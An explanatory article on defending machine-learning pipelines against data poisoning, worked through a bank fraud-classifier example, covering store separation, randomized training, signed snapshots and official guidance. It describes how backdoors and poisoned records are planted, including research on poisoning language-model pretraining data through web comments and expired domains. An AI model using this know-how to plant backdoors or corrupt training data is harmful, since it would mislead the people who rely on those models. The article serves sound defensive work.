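# Separating training, validation and production data, and randomizing training, as defences against data poisoning

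## Data poisoning and the data sets it can reach

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds, changes or removes records so that the trained model misbehaves. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors and models trained on medical and financial tables.

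Two controls limit what an attacker can do after reaching one part of the process. Defenders can keep training, validation and production data separate, and they can randomize which records a model learns from, their order, and which of several models receives them. Each control includes several practices, and an organisation may use only one of those practices.

### How a model learns, and from which records

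A labelled record pairs a description with an answer. For a card payment the description might hold the amount, the hour, the country and a code for the merchant, and the answer is "fraud" or "legitimate". A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which turns a description into a prediction. Training is a search for the parameter values whose predictions come closest to the recorded answers. With n records, where xᵢ is a description and yᵢ its label, the training algorithm looks for the parameters θ that minimise

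L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model and the loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Many algorithms work through the records in small batches and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch. The sum gives every record the same weight, whether it is legitimate or planted, and an attacker who adds m records adds m terms.

A model with enough parameters can memorise its training records, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Teams therefore hold some records back. A bank with 1,000,000 labelled card transactions, 1% of them fraud, might use 800,000 as a training set to determine the parameters of several candidate classifiers. It then uses a validation set of 100,000 to choose between the candidates and to fix settings such as the score above which it blocks a payment. Choosing this way is a mild form of fitting, so the bank leaves the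 last 100,000 records, the test set, untouched until it judges the finished model.

Production data is the data that arrives after launch, such as live payments and feedback on them, including cardholders' complaints about charges. The model first uses this data to make predictions. *Known Security Risks of ML Systems*, from O'Reilly, points out that many systems also have a feedback loop that collects new data and uses it to retrain the model, so a production record may later become a training record.

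In security writing, "validation" can also mean inspecting records for format, source or anomalies. "Data check" is a less ambiguous name for that inspection. A bank may check every incoming record but have no validation set, or have a validation set but check no incoming records.

### Three aims of a poisoning attack

*Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, published by InfoQ, a news site for software developers, counts only deliberate manipulation as poisoning and treats random errors and accidental mislabelling as noise. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly. Attackers use data poisoning for three aims, which differ greatly in how many records they require and how visible the damage is.

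Some attackers want to degrade a model so badly that nobody can use it. NIST describes an attack by Nelson and colleagues on a spam filter. They generated training emails that counted as spam but contained long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. A cruder method is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies records with wrong labels. Making a model unusable this way may require mislabelling a large percentage of the data. The damage also shows up in standard performance measures, so a team that monitors them will usually notice.

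Other attackers want the model to give the wrong answer on chosen inputs, such as one person's loan application or one file, while everything else works. An attacker who controls labels can do this by inserting a few similar records with the label they want. Researchers have therefore spent more effort on the harder case, clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct and the attacker crafts only the descriptions. In a feature collision, for example, the attacker subtly alters a correctly labelled image until the model's internal representation of it overlaps with that of the target. The model then confuses the two, but a human reviewer sees nothing wrong with the image or its label.

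A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In BadNets, the first published example (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. To use a backdoor, the attacker must be able to put the trigger into live inputs as well as into the training data. Performance on ordinary inputs stays high, so a validation set of ordinary inputs may not reveal the backdoor.

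Sources classify poisoning attacks differently. NIST treats targeted poisoning and backdoors as separate classes. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the volunteer-run Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses "targeted data poisoning" and "backdoor" as synonyms and calls general degradation "sabotage". As an example of a targeted attack, it describes an attacker manipulating a fraud-detection model to ignore transactions of one specific amount.

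### The fraud example

Suppose an attacker plans to run stolen cards through one merchant account and wants the bank's classifier to let the payments pass. The attacker inserts 500 records into the bank's data. Each is labelled "legitimate" and carries that merchant's code, which is the trigger. Their other fields resemble those of the planned fraudulent payments.

Five hundred records among a million is 0.05%, which sounds negligible. But the share of the whole data set is the wrong figure to look at. Consider only the records that have both this merchant code and the look of fraud, and say the bank already holds k of them, all real frauds with correct labels. If the model is flexible enough to treat this group separately, and if training uses the standard logarithmic loss, the fraud probability that minimises the loss on the group is simply the proportion of fraud labels in it. After the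 attacker adds m records, that proportion is

p = k / (k + m)

With k = 20 and m = 500, p falls from 100% to about 4%. Twenty-one planted records would have been enough to bring it below 50%. These numbers somewhat overstate the attacker's power, because a simpler model, which blends the group with its neighbours, would be harder to move. The general pattern agrees with NIST's report that subpopulation poisoning, an attack on all inputs that share certain features, needs few records, in proportion to the size of the subpopulation. The fraud example fits the definitions of subpopulation poisoning and a backdoor equally well.

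The bank could sometimes find the attacker's 500 records and delete them, especially if the attacker is careless. But NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for the subpopulation case. It also cites Khaddaj and colleagues, who showed that without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. In the fraud example, a merchant whose customers make large, odd-looking but honest purchases would leave much the same records as the attacker did. The records differ in where they came from and who could write them, which the bank has to establish by some means other than inspecting the data. This is the main argument for controls on the pipeline, since a cleaning algorithm works only from the records.

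The timing of the attack also matters. The table compares poisoned data inserted before the bank's random split with poisoned data inserted directly into the finished training set.

| Data set | Genuine records | Of these, fraud (about) | Poisoned, if inserted before the split | Poisoned, if inserted into the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 800,000 | 8,000 | about 400 | 500 |
| Validation | 100,000 | 1,000 | about 50 | 0 |
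| Test | 100,000 | 1,000 | about 50 | 0 |

### What "separation" can mean

When a bank reports that its training and validation data are separate, it may mean only that the two sets share no records. Every competent team separates them this way, whether or not it expects an attacker, to prevent a model from scoring well by memorizing answers. This is a weak defence against poisoning. If an attacker inserts records before the data are split, the training, validation and production sets all contain poison even though they share no records.

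A stricter claim is that no person or program has permission to write to both the training and validation stores. Someone who steals a data engineer's password can then corrupt the training set but cannot adjust the validation set to match. OWASP recommends this kind of arrangement, which it calls "segregate data", with separate storage areas for externally obtained data, application development, data engineering, training and operation, each open only to those who need it. Permission to read can also be granted without permission to write, since an application engineer may need to read training records but not change them.

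Separate permissions do not stop poisoned records from reaching the training store through authorized transfers. Suppose a bank runs a nightly job that is authorized to copy the previous day's payments, with any labels they have acquired, from the production store to the training store. An attacker can then add records to the training data by making payments, without any access to the training store. OWASP gives the example of fake accounts that post positive reviews of a product so that a recommendation model retrained on those reviews promotes it. To defend against this, the bank also needs separation in the sense that no records move between stores unchecked. New records stay in a quarantine store until they have passed data checks.

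The three properties (shared records, shared write permission and unchecked flow) are largely independent. A bank's data sets can have no records in common and still sit in one folder that forty people can edit. Even if the bank restricts write permission carefully, an automatic job can move data between the sets unchecked. Checking whether data is "separated" therefore means comparing record identifiers to find shared records, listing access rights to find shared write permission, and mapping the jobs that move data to find unchecked flow.

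### What "randomized training" can mean

Random splitting assigns each record to the training, validation or test set by chance, so an attacker who adds records before the split cannot choose which set they end up in. Poisoned records can still reach all three sets. In the table, 400 are in the training set and 50 each are in the validation and test sets.

Randomizing training varies which records from the training set a run uses and the order in which the algorithm processes them. This makes attacks that depend on certain records arriving together or last unreliable. The fraud attack does not depend on either. If the bank trains on a random half of its records, k and m both shrink by about half, and p stays the same.

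A team can also add noise to the records, labels or parameter updates during training, so that no small group of records has a precise effect on the result. NIST mentions that Rosenfeld and colleagues used such noise to protect against label flipping, and that Ma and colleagues proposed using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can influence the output. NIST warns that differential privacy may make models less accurate. OWASP adds that noise in the stored records does not stop an attacker who can write to the store afterwards, so the team has to add the noise inside a training environment that the attacker cannot reach.

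A team can train many models on random parts of the data and combine their predictions, for instance by a vote, so that poisoned data in one part corrupts only the model trained on that part.

These practices all depend on secrecy. A program derives its "random" choices from a starting number, the random seed, and an attacker who knows the seed and the code can work out the choices in advance. According to NIST, an attacker with access to source code might also tamper with the random number generator.

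### What OWASP recommends

Many practitioners will encounter separation and randomization in OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 before they read any of the research. Its entry ML02:2023 lists eight measures against data poisoning (OWASP, 2023). One is to separate training data from production data. Another is to test the model on a validation set that was not used in training, which OWASP says can help to detect poisoning. A third is to train several models on different subsets of the training data and predict with the ensemble, because, OWASP reasons, an attacker would then have to compromise more than one model. The other five are data checks, secure storage, access control, monitoring with audits, and anomaly detection.

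OWASP supports none of the eight with an experiment, a figure or a citation. The text is from version 0.3 of a draft, and OWASP warns on the project's introductory page that the work changes frequently. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, still includes the entry in the reference list *OWASP ML Security Top 10* of its AI governance framework. InfoQ repeats the advice on separating training from production data almost word for word, also without evidence. These repetitions should probably not count as separate sources for the recommendation.

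The advice is too loose to audit against, though none of this makes it wrong. OWASP does not specify whether "Separate the training data from the production data" refers to records, permissions or data flows. Its validation advice requires only that the model has not trained on the validation records. The bank meets that requirement even when 50 of the attacker's records are in its validation set. A classifier that has learned the backdoor will be marked correct on those 50 records and score slightly better.

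The claim about ensembles depends on how many of the models the poison reaches. If the bank splits its training set at random among ten models, each receives about 40 of the 400 planted records and perhaps one or two of the real frauds that contradict them, so all ten may learn to trust the merchant code. OWASP concedes the point in general terms in its separate guide to development-time threats, which says that an ensemble helps less the more poisoned samples the data set contains.

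## What an attacker gains from each stage of the pipeline

A stolen password or a dishonest supplier usually gives an attacker write access to one part of a pipeline. The damage depends on where that part is and what it feeds. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the stages of a model's life as security boundaries as well as steps in time. It also warns that the word "poisoning" is too broad, since attackers can poison evaluation benchmarks and monitoring logs as well as training data.

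The fraud attack is a backdoor, so the attacker needs the trigger in live payments as well as in the training data. Putting it in live payments takes no extra work, because every payment through the merchant account carries the merchant code. The bank therefore has to stop the attack mainly in the training pipeline.

### Seven places where an attacker can write

The table compares two extreme arrangements. In the shared one, any internal account can write to every store, and records move between stores unchecked. In the separate one, each store has its own writers, new records wait in quarantine for data checks, and the model trains in an environment that nobody upstream can write to. In both, the bank buys some of its labelled payments from an outside company, holds 20 genuine frauds that resemble the ones the attacker plans at their merchant, and splits its records at random.

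| Where the attacker can write | If all stores are shared | If the stores are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside source | The 500 planted records flow in unchecked: about 400 reach the training set and 50 each the validation and test sets | The same spread, unless data checks catch the records in quarantine |
| Collection | The attacker alters payments on arrival, and can also edit older records in every set | The attacker alters new arrivals only |
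| Preparation | One changed line in a script marks this merchant's payments "legitimate" in all three sets, and the attacker can reverse later corrections | The changed line still affects all three sets, but the bank can check the script's output in the training environment |
| Stored training set | The attacker plants 500 records and adjusts the validation and test sets to match | The attacker plants 500 records; the validation and test sets stay honest, with about two of the merchant's frauds in each |
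| Stored validation set | The attacker can go on to edit the training set | The attacker cannot plant the backdoor, but can distort the choice of model and of blocking threshold |
| Training job | The attacker can add records during the run, change settings or replace the model, then falsify the test results | The attacker can still corrupt the model, but cannot alter a test that the bank runs elsewhere |
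| Production feedback | Staged payments that nobody disputes become "legitimate" records in the next training and validation sets | The same records wait in quarantine, and those that resemble honest trade may pass |

Preparation often includes labelling, and changing a label does more for the attacker than adding a record. A planted record dilutes the genuine frauds, whereas a flipped label removes one of them and puts a false record in its place. If the attacker flips f of the k fraud labels, the proportion of fraud in the group becomes

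p = (k − f) / k

With k = 20, flipping eleven labels brings p down to 45%, whereas an attacker who plants records needs 21 of them to get p below half. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker who can change only labels. This attacker knows the family of models the victim will choose from, but not the training procedure, the loss function or the parameters, and succeeds if the trained model gives one chosen input the wrong label. An employee of a labelling firm would fit this description well.

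An attacker who can influence how a team divides its data may not need to edit the genuine records. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) lists such influence as one of 78 risks. In the fraud example, the attacker could keep all 20 genuine frauds out of the training set. A few planted records would then be the model's only evidence about such payments at this merchant.

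Write access to the validation set alone is weaker, but can still do harm. Suppose the bank sets its blocking threshold as low as it can while blocking at most 0.1% of the legitimate payments in the validation set. If the set contains 99,000 legitimate payments, the bank can block up to 99 of them. The attacker adds 100 records that look like blatant fraud and labels them "legitimate". Blocking all 100 would exceed the limit, so the bank has to raise the threshold until at least one of them passes, and every real fraud with a lower score passes too. The bank would notice if its fraud detection collapsed, so a patient attacker would plant records that look less blatantly fraudulent and move the threshold less.

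The training job is the most powerful position of the seven. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of attackers who cooperate, names several roles from which someone can poison a model: data owner, data provider, model trainer, model provider and code provider. It notes that data owners and data providers cannot change the model's settings. Whoever controls the training job can change them, and McGraw and colleagues consider hard-to-detect changes of this kind an ideal attack for an insider. NIST adds that an attacker who controls the source code can install a backdoor without touching the stored data, particularly where a company has outsourced its training. Such an attack could succeed even if the bank kept its data stores perfectly separate.

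### The rule of position

A check protects only against poison added before it runs, and only if the attacker cannot change the data afterwards. This rule generalizes OWASP's warning about noise in stored records.

Suppose the bank inspects purchased records on arrival and then hands them to the preparation team. The inspection may catch a dishonest supplier, but not a preparation engineer who changes labels the next day. The bank could repeat the inspection after preparation, but if the same engineer can write to the inspected copy, they can change the labels after that inspection too. OWASP recommends securing the training environment separately from the rest of the engineering environment. This separation does not itself detect poisoning, but it lets checks inside the training environment cover both the supplier and preparation stages, because nobody from those stages can write there afterwards.

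Early checks are still useful because preparation may discard the delivery date or the supplier's name, and without those details an inspector at the training stage may be unable to tell where a suspicious record came from.

The rule also explains a weakness of some public image collections. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses rather than the images themselves. As *SAGE* (2026) recounts, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of such a data set by buying expired domains it pointed to. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Even if someone inspected every image when the list was new, the new owner of a domain can serve a different image to everyone who downloads it later. OWASP recommends storing a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the item does.

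Hashing follows the same rule. The team computes the hash before the tampering, but the protection comes from the comparison at download, which happens after it. The comparison covers only the time since the team recorded the hash, so an image that was already poisoned will match. Hashing also achieves little if the attacker can replace the stored hash. For a similar reason, OWASP advises teams to protect their detection programs and the data those programs rely on.

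A well-placed check that nobody can edit still fails if it can't detect the poison. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that preprocessing often fails to remove skilfully disguised samples. An auditor can therefore use the rule of position to identify checks that cannot work, but not to confirm that the others do.

### The independence argument and its main failure

McGraw and colleagues recommend what security engineers call defence in depth, layers of protection arranged so that another may hold when one fails. They also recommend dividing a system into compartments, like the sealed chambers of a submarine, and concede that the chambers did not save the Kursk in 2000. Applied to the training and validation stores, the argument for separation runs as follows:

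1. To get a poisoned model approved, an attacker must corrupt both the training set and the validation set.
2. No authorized transfer carries poison from one store to the other, or from a common origin into both.
3. Breaching one store makes a breach of the other no more likely.
4. Therefore the probability of a successful attack is the probability of breaching one store multiplied by the probability of breaching the other.

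If each store has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, both fall in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. (The 5% is an illustration and not a measurement.)

The assumption that the attacker needs both stores is reasonable for sabotage, since a ruined model would do badly on an untampered validation set, but it is much weaker for a backdoor. The validation set contains 1,000 frauds, including about two of the bank's 20 relevant ones. A backdoored model that misses both catches 0.2 percentage points less fraud than it should, which the bank could easily mistake for chance. The fraud attacker can leave the validation store alone, so the relevant probability is still 5%.

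The assumption about transfers fails whenever the data is poisoned before it is split, as the first row of the table shows. The attacker then doesn't need to breach any store.

Independence is the assumption that fails most often in practice, or so the number of possible shared causes suggests. If one administrator account opens both stores, and stealing that account is the usual way into either, both fall together and the figure stays near 5%. Intermediate cases are easy to calculate. Let s be the probability of an event that opens both stores, and let q be the probability that an attacker breaches a given store separately when no such event occurs. Then

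P(both) = s + (1 − s) · q²

If s is 1%, q must be about 4% to keep each store's total risk at 5%. P(both) is then 1.16%, more than four times the 0.25% it would be if the stores were independent. Halving q by better securing the individual stores lowers P(both) only to 1.04%, while halving s lowers it to 0.66%. A bank in this position should therefore spend its next month of work on the shared account.

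A shared account is one of several ways that a single breach can expose more than one data store. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, published with partner agencies from 18 other countries, lists the compromise of hosting and management infrastructure first among its risk scenarios. It also warns that connections between systems let an attacker move from one to another. An attacker who has breached the training store may find the passwords and documentation needed to access the validation store, even if the two stores share no account.

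An architecture diagram may not show any of this. McGraw and colleagues caution that the logical boundaries in a pipeline often make poor trust boundaries, and that many container-based systems put everything in one large container with no internal barriers. Two boxes labelled "training" and "validation" may be two folders on one machine. The next section explains how to enforce the boundary with permissions and write-once storage.

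Training and validation data can also share a source of corruption outside the computers. If the bank buys both sets of records from one supplier, that supplier can alter them so that they agree. If an employee of a labelling firm flips eleven of the merchant's 20 fraud labels before the random split, the validation set will probably contain some of the flips too. If a single script prepares all the records, an attacker needs to change it only once, because the changed line runs on every record. Separate copies of the script help only if different people approve changes to them.

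OWASP notes that an insider could carry out several of the attacks on its list, which includes altering data in storage and in transit. McGraw and colleagues observe that poisoning suits an insider who wants to avoid discovery, because subtle changes to a training set are hard to spot. Dividing the permissions between two employees prevents one insider from holding them all, but it leaves the risk of collusion, which Duddu and colleagues define as explicit coordination in which one attack improves another. They study cooperation between attackers who act during training and attackers who use the finished model. For example, a dishonest data engineer could work with a gang that has stolen cards, and neither would need the other's access.

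### Attackers whom separation does not touch

An attacker who poisons a public source before the victim collects data from it does not need to break into the training database, because the victim's own collection program brings in the poisoned data. ANSSI judges that compromising a training database takes significant effort, partly because developers have improved their practices, and this may well be true when the attacker has to break into a properly guarded one.

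Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work against language models, which learn from enormous collections of web text. Their attacker has no access to the developer's code, data or machines, and merely posts comments on other people's web pages. The researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the stored copies with planted questions and answers, then ran these pages through the text extraction and filters that developers use. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. The probability that a planted comment on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data is the product:

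0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who commented wherever possible would thus reach about twice as large a share of documents as Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3, an open training collection. Far fewer documents may be enough. Graf and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training. If the attack works on 0.13% of pages, poisoning 250 means trying roughly 190,000. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, and by the same figures about 6,300 comments on pages that do have one would suffice. The estimate doesn't account for moderators deleting spam, so the real number is probably higher, but automated commenting could still post that many.

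The filters were correctly placed under the rule above, between the source and the training set. They failed because they test for quality, and the planted comments were of ordinary quality. The filters passed 7.2% of genuine comments, not much more than the 5.5% of planted ones. But advertisements were a poor route for poison, because the extracted text does not include their content. That protection is an unintended result of how crawlers read pages, so a developer who changed the extraction tool might lose it without noticing.

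Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing small amounts of poison that favoured one company over a competitor, and the models' preferences shifted toward that company. Later training on clean instructions reduced the shift but did not remove it. About 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% remained in one with 709 million parameters.

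Some of the records a bank uses to train its fraud classifier come from people it does not control. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, points out that such learning makes the training population part of the attack surface. For example, unless a data check stops the fraud attacker's staged payments, the bank's own authorized jobs will copy them into its data stores without the attacker having to break in.

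Separation also does little against the supplier of a ready-made model. If the bank buys a trained classifier and only fine-tunes it on its own records, any backdoor is already in the parameters when the model arrives. OWASP notes that the buyer cannot protect the parameters while the supplier holds them, so the buyer has to rely on choosing suppliers carefully and on defences that work on a trained model.

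## Separating the stores, the permissions and the hand-offs

A bank can separate the stages of its pipeline with ordinary cloud permissions, hashes and digital signatures. The order of the work matters because each step relies on earlier ones. For example, the bank cannot restrict access to a store that nobody has listed, and signing records achieves little if forty people can still edit them.

### Listing and dividing the stores

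The bank starts by listing every data store, the people and programs that can read it or write to it, and the jobs that copy records in or out. The list should also include the preparation script, the table of corrected labels and the file that assigns each record to a set, because an attacker can poison the data indirectly by editing any of them. The bank should take the permissions from the cloud provider's access records, including group memberships and the accounts that programs use, and not from an architecture diagram. It can then count the accounts, including administrator accounts, that can write to both the training set and the validation set, with a target of zero.

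Next, the bank gives each stage its own cloud account, which some providers call a project, with its own users, permissions and stored files. Normally an account's users cannot open another account's files until someone grants an exception, so the list of exceptions also shows how records move between stages. Folders in one shared account can have separate permissions too, but anyone with a single administrator's password may be able to open them all.

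Separate accounts achieve little if one central login administers them all. In the earlier calculation, a shared event with a probability of 1% raised the chance of losing both stores to 1.16%. Suppose that event is the theft of the central administrator's password, and the bank now requires two administrators to approve any change of permissions. If each has a 1% chance of having their password stolen, and the thefts are independent, the probability of the shared event falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, and the chance of losing both stores falls to about 0.17%. This is a best case, since one convincing email may fool both administrators.

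P-SSCRM's *Environmental separation*, part of a framework for managing risks in the software supply chain, lists model training among the environments that a company should separate with network segmentation and access control. It also recommends that remote access to the build environment, where software is assembled, be rare, be logged and require approval from several people. A bank could reasonably apply the same rule to its training account.

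The training job should be able to read its data but not write to it. Its only output is a model, which it can save in a different store. OWASP points out that outside software, including training frameworks and data-processing libraries, runs inside the development environment, where a malicious component could poison the data. With read-only access, such a component can still ruin the model it helps train, but it cannot alter the stored records, so the bank can remove the component and retrain from those records.

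### Freezing and signing each release

Suppose the bank prepares a new version of its data once a month. It should save each version as a snapshot, a dated copy, in write-once storage, where files can't be changed or deleted before a chosen date. Some products let an administrator lift the lock early, so the bank should switch that option off or require two people to use it. Corrections go into the next snapshot.

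*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar arrangement for databases. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only database in which every lasting change to an item becomes a new entry and whoever revises the data signs the revision. They acknowledge that the owner may need to delete older material. A bank may also have to delete customers' payment records under privacy law, so the lock should expire before the bank's right to keep the data does.

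A release job then writes and signs a manifest, which lists the snapshot's records with a hash of each. Without the signature, an attacker who can edit the list could replace the hashes. Signing requires a secret key, which the attacker would also have to steal, while anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The bank should therefore keep the secret key in a separate signing service, not in a file beside the data.

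For a large data set, a structure called a Merkle tree reduces the manifest to one short value. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on poisoning models that learn from sound recordings, includes an implementation. For each recording, the program joins the identifier, the label y, the hash of the sound file and the hash of the features computed from it, and then hashes the result:

leafᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ(sound) ‖ hᵢ(features))

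SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining end to end. The program hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, the root. Flipping one label changes its leaf and every hash above it, including the root. To prove that a record belongs to the snapshot, the bank needs only one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, or 20 hashes for 800,000 payments. A labelling firm could therefore confirm that the bank had kept its label for one payment without seeing the other 799,999.

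A bank would use a hash of the payment's description in place of the two sound hashes. It should also include the name of the set (training, validation or test) in each leaf. Otherwise an attacker could move the merchant's 20 genuine frauds out of the training set without changing any leaf. *Poisoned Acoustics* also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log. Someone who stole the signing key could then sign a new manifest but not remove the old root, so the substitution would be detectable.

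All this is useful only if the next stage refuses data that does not match. In the pipeline from *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if it does not match. The NSA advises organisations to "abort the training and conduct a comprehensive database audit" if a check fails.

An attacker may still get around file verification. If the training job verifies the files and then reads them again from a store that others can write to, the attacker can swap them in between, so the job should hash the same bytes that it trains on. The attacker could also present last year's snapshot, from before the bank corrected some labels, because the old manifest's signature is still valid, unless the job knows which release number to expect.

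Finally, releasing a snapshot should take two people, one to propose it and another to approve it. A million rows are too many for the approver to review, so they need a summary of the changes. Because the previous snapshot is intact, the bank can list the records added, removed or relabelled since then, grouped by source and by merchant. The attacker's 500 payments look ordinary individually, but in the summary they appear as 500 new "legitimate" records at a single merchant, which stands out unless the merchant is busy. Eleven flipped labels are harder to hide, because it is rare for that many frauds to be relabelled as legitimate between snapshots.

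### The bank's roles and rights

The table applies these steps to the fraud classifier. No role has any permission beyond those in its row.

| Role | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Collection job | Live payments, supplier deliveries | Quarantine |
| Labelling staff | Payments awaiting a label | New, signed label entries |
| Data engineer | Quarantine, draft releases | Proposed changes to the preparation script |
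| Preparation job | Quarantined records that passed the data checks, label entries | Draft releases |
| Approver | Draft releases, proposed script changes, summaries of differences | Approvals |
| Release job in the training account | Approved training drafts | New training snapshots and manifests |
| Release job in the evaluation account | Approved validation and test drafts | New validation and test snapshots and manifests |
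| Training job | Training snapshots and manifests | Candidate models |
| Evaluation job | Validation and test snapshots and manifests, candidate models | Scores |
| Payment service | The approved model | Live payments and predictions |
| Administrators | Access logs | Permissions, two people together |

Programs fill most of these roles, so a small team can manage the arrangement as long as nobody approves their own changes. The bank has to store every snapshot and accept some delay before each release.

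An attacker who steals the data engineer's password can propose a line of code that marks the merchant's payments "legitimate", but the approver has to accept it. The approver's password alone is of little use because it doesn't allow changes to data. As in the earlier analysis, the evaluation account still holds too few of this merchant's frauds to expose the backdoor reliably, and the same preparation job still feeds both accounts. A later section describes validation sets that arrive by another route.

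A dishonest supplier doesn't need a password to submit poisoned data, because the collection job carries the supplier's 500 records into quarantine. If they pass the data checks and the approver accepts them, the release job hashes and signs them like any others. Every later integrity check on them will then succeed even if the records are harmful, because a matching hash proves only that a record hasn't changed. The write-once lock will also protect them just as it does the honest records.

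### What official guidance asks for

ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard that catalogues security controls, includes a control (8.31) on separating development, test and production environments. According to OWASP, this control covers machine learning only partly. In ordinary software projects, developers test with invented data and the sensitive records are in production, so companies concentrate on keeping developers out of production. But a fraud model has to learn from real payments, which puts sensitive records in the development environment. A bank could keep every developer out of production and still let them all edit the training set.

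OWASP therefore recommends dividing the development environment further, using its five separate storage areas. It also notes that ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, does not explicitly cover the development environment. A company that follows that standard should add its training, validation and test data to its list of protected assets.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more direct: "Developers shall also create dedicated environments for development and model tuning activities." Technical controls must enforce the separation and the principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access they need. The Code is voluntary, and "shall" marks a requirement only within it. The government explains that training data from non-public sources should be present only in the training and development environments,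 which is mainly a concern about leaks. A company could satisfy the provision while letting one account write to both its training and validation sets, so an auditor concerned with poisoning has to ask for more than compliance.

The Code's provision on hashes has a similar gap, because it requires developers to release hashes of the model components they share but does not mention data sets. Developers must document where public training data came from. The UK government recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the time of collection, so that developers can later tell whether a reported attack affected their data.

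Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a government-commissioned companion to the Code, applies it to a hypothetical software company with a fraud-detection model. Data scientists can access the training data, and machine-learning engineers can tune the model. Changes to critical data and models go through automated pipelines with approvals, and any change made outside them triggers an alert. Sotiropoulos also suggests using anonymised or synthetic payments for development work. That suits engineers who build the software around the model, but a model trained on synthetic payments would learn only the patterns that their creator thought to include. Because the company is hypothetical, the guide is not evidence that real firms work this way.

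The European standards body ETSI has since turned the Code into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it adopted on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), repeats the provision on dedicated environments word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. This deadline does not oblige companies to comply, though a contract or a regulator might. The standard lists the EU's AI Act only as an informative reference. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives auditors guidance on assessing a system against the standard.

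The non-binding guidance from NSA and its partners is stricter than the Code on data integrity. It also calls for training, development and evaluation sets that do not overlap, but to measure statistical bias rather than to stop an attacker. For web data, the agencies largely repeat the remedies from a 2023 paper that showed how cheaply an outsider could poison public datasets.

### Web data that changes after someone has checked it

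Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the consequences. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could do so in practice. They described two attacks that exploit the time between when one person sees the data and when another does.

In one attack, someone buys expired domains that appear in collections such as LAION-400M, which pair web addresses with captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. In 2022 they looked up the domains in ten collections and priced those that were for sale. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought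 in six of them and in one later collection.

| Collection | Released | Images on expired domains | Images for sale at $1,000 (at least) | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the researchers' warning |
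| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |

Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, but new lists can contain them too. An attacker could have bought the expired domains behind 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day of its release, because collecting it took nearly a year and some domains lapsed in the meantime.

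To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each collection and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then tested whether poisoning a very small share of the data could do harm. A domain's owner controls the image but not its caption on the list, so they chose images whose captions already suited the attack and replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The attack made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time, and made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe over 90% of the time. They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found no malicious case.

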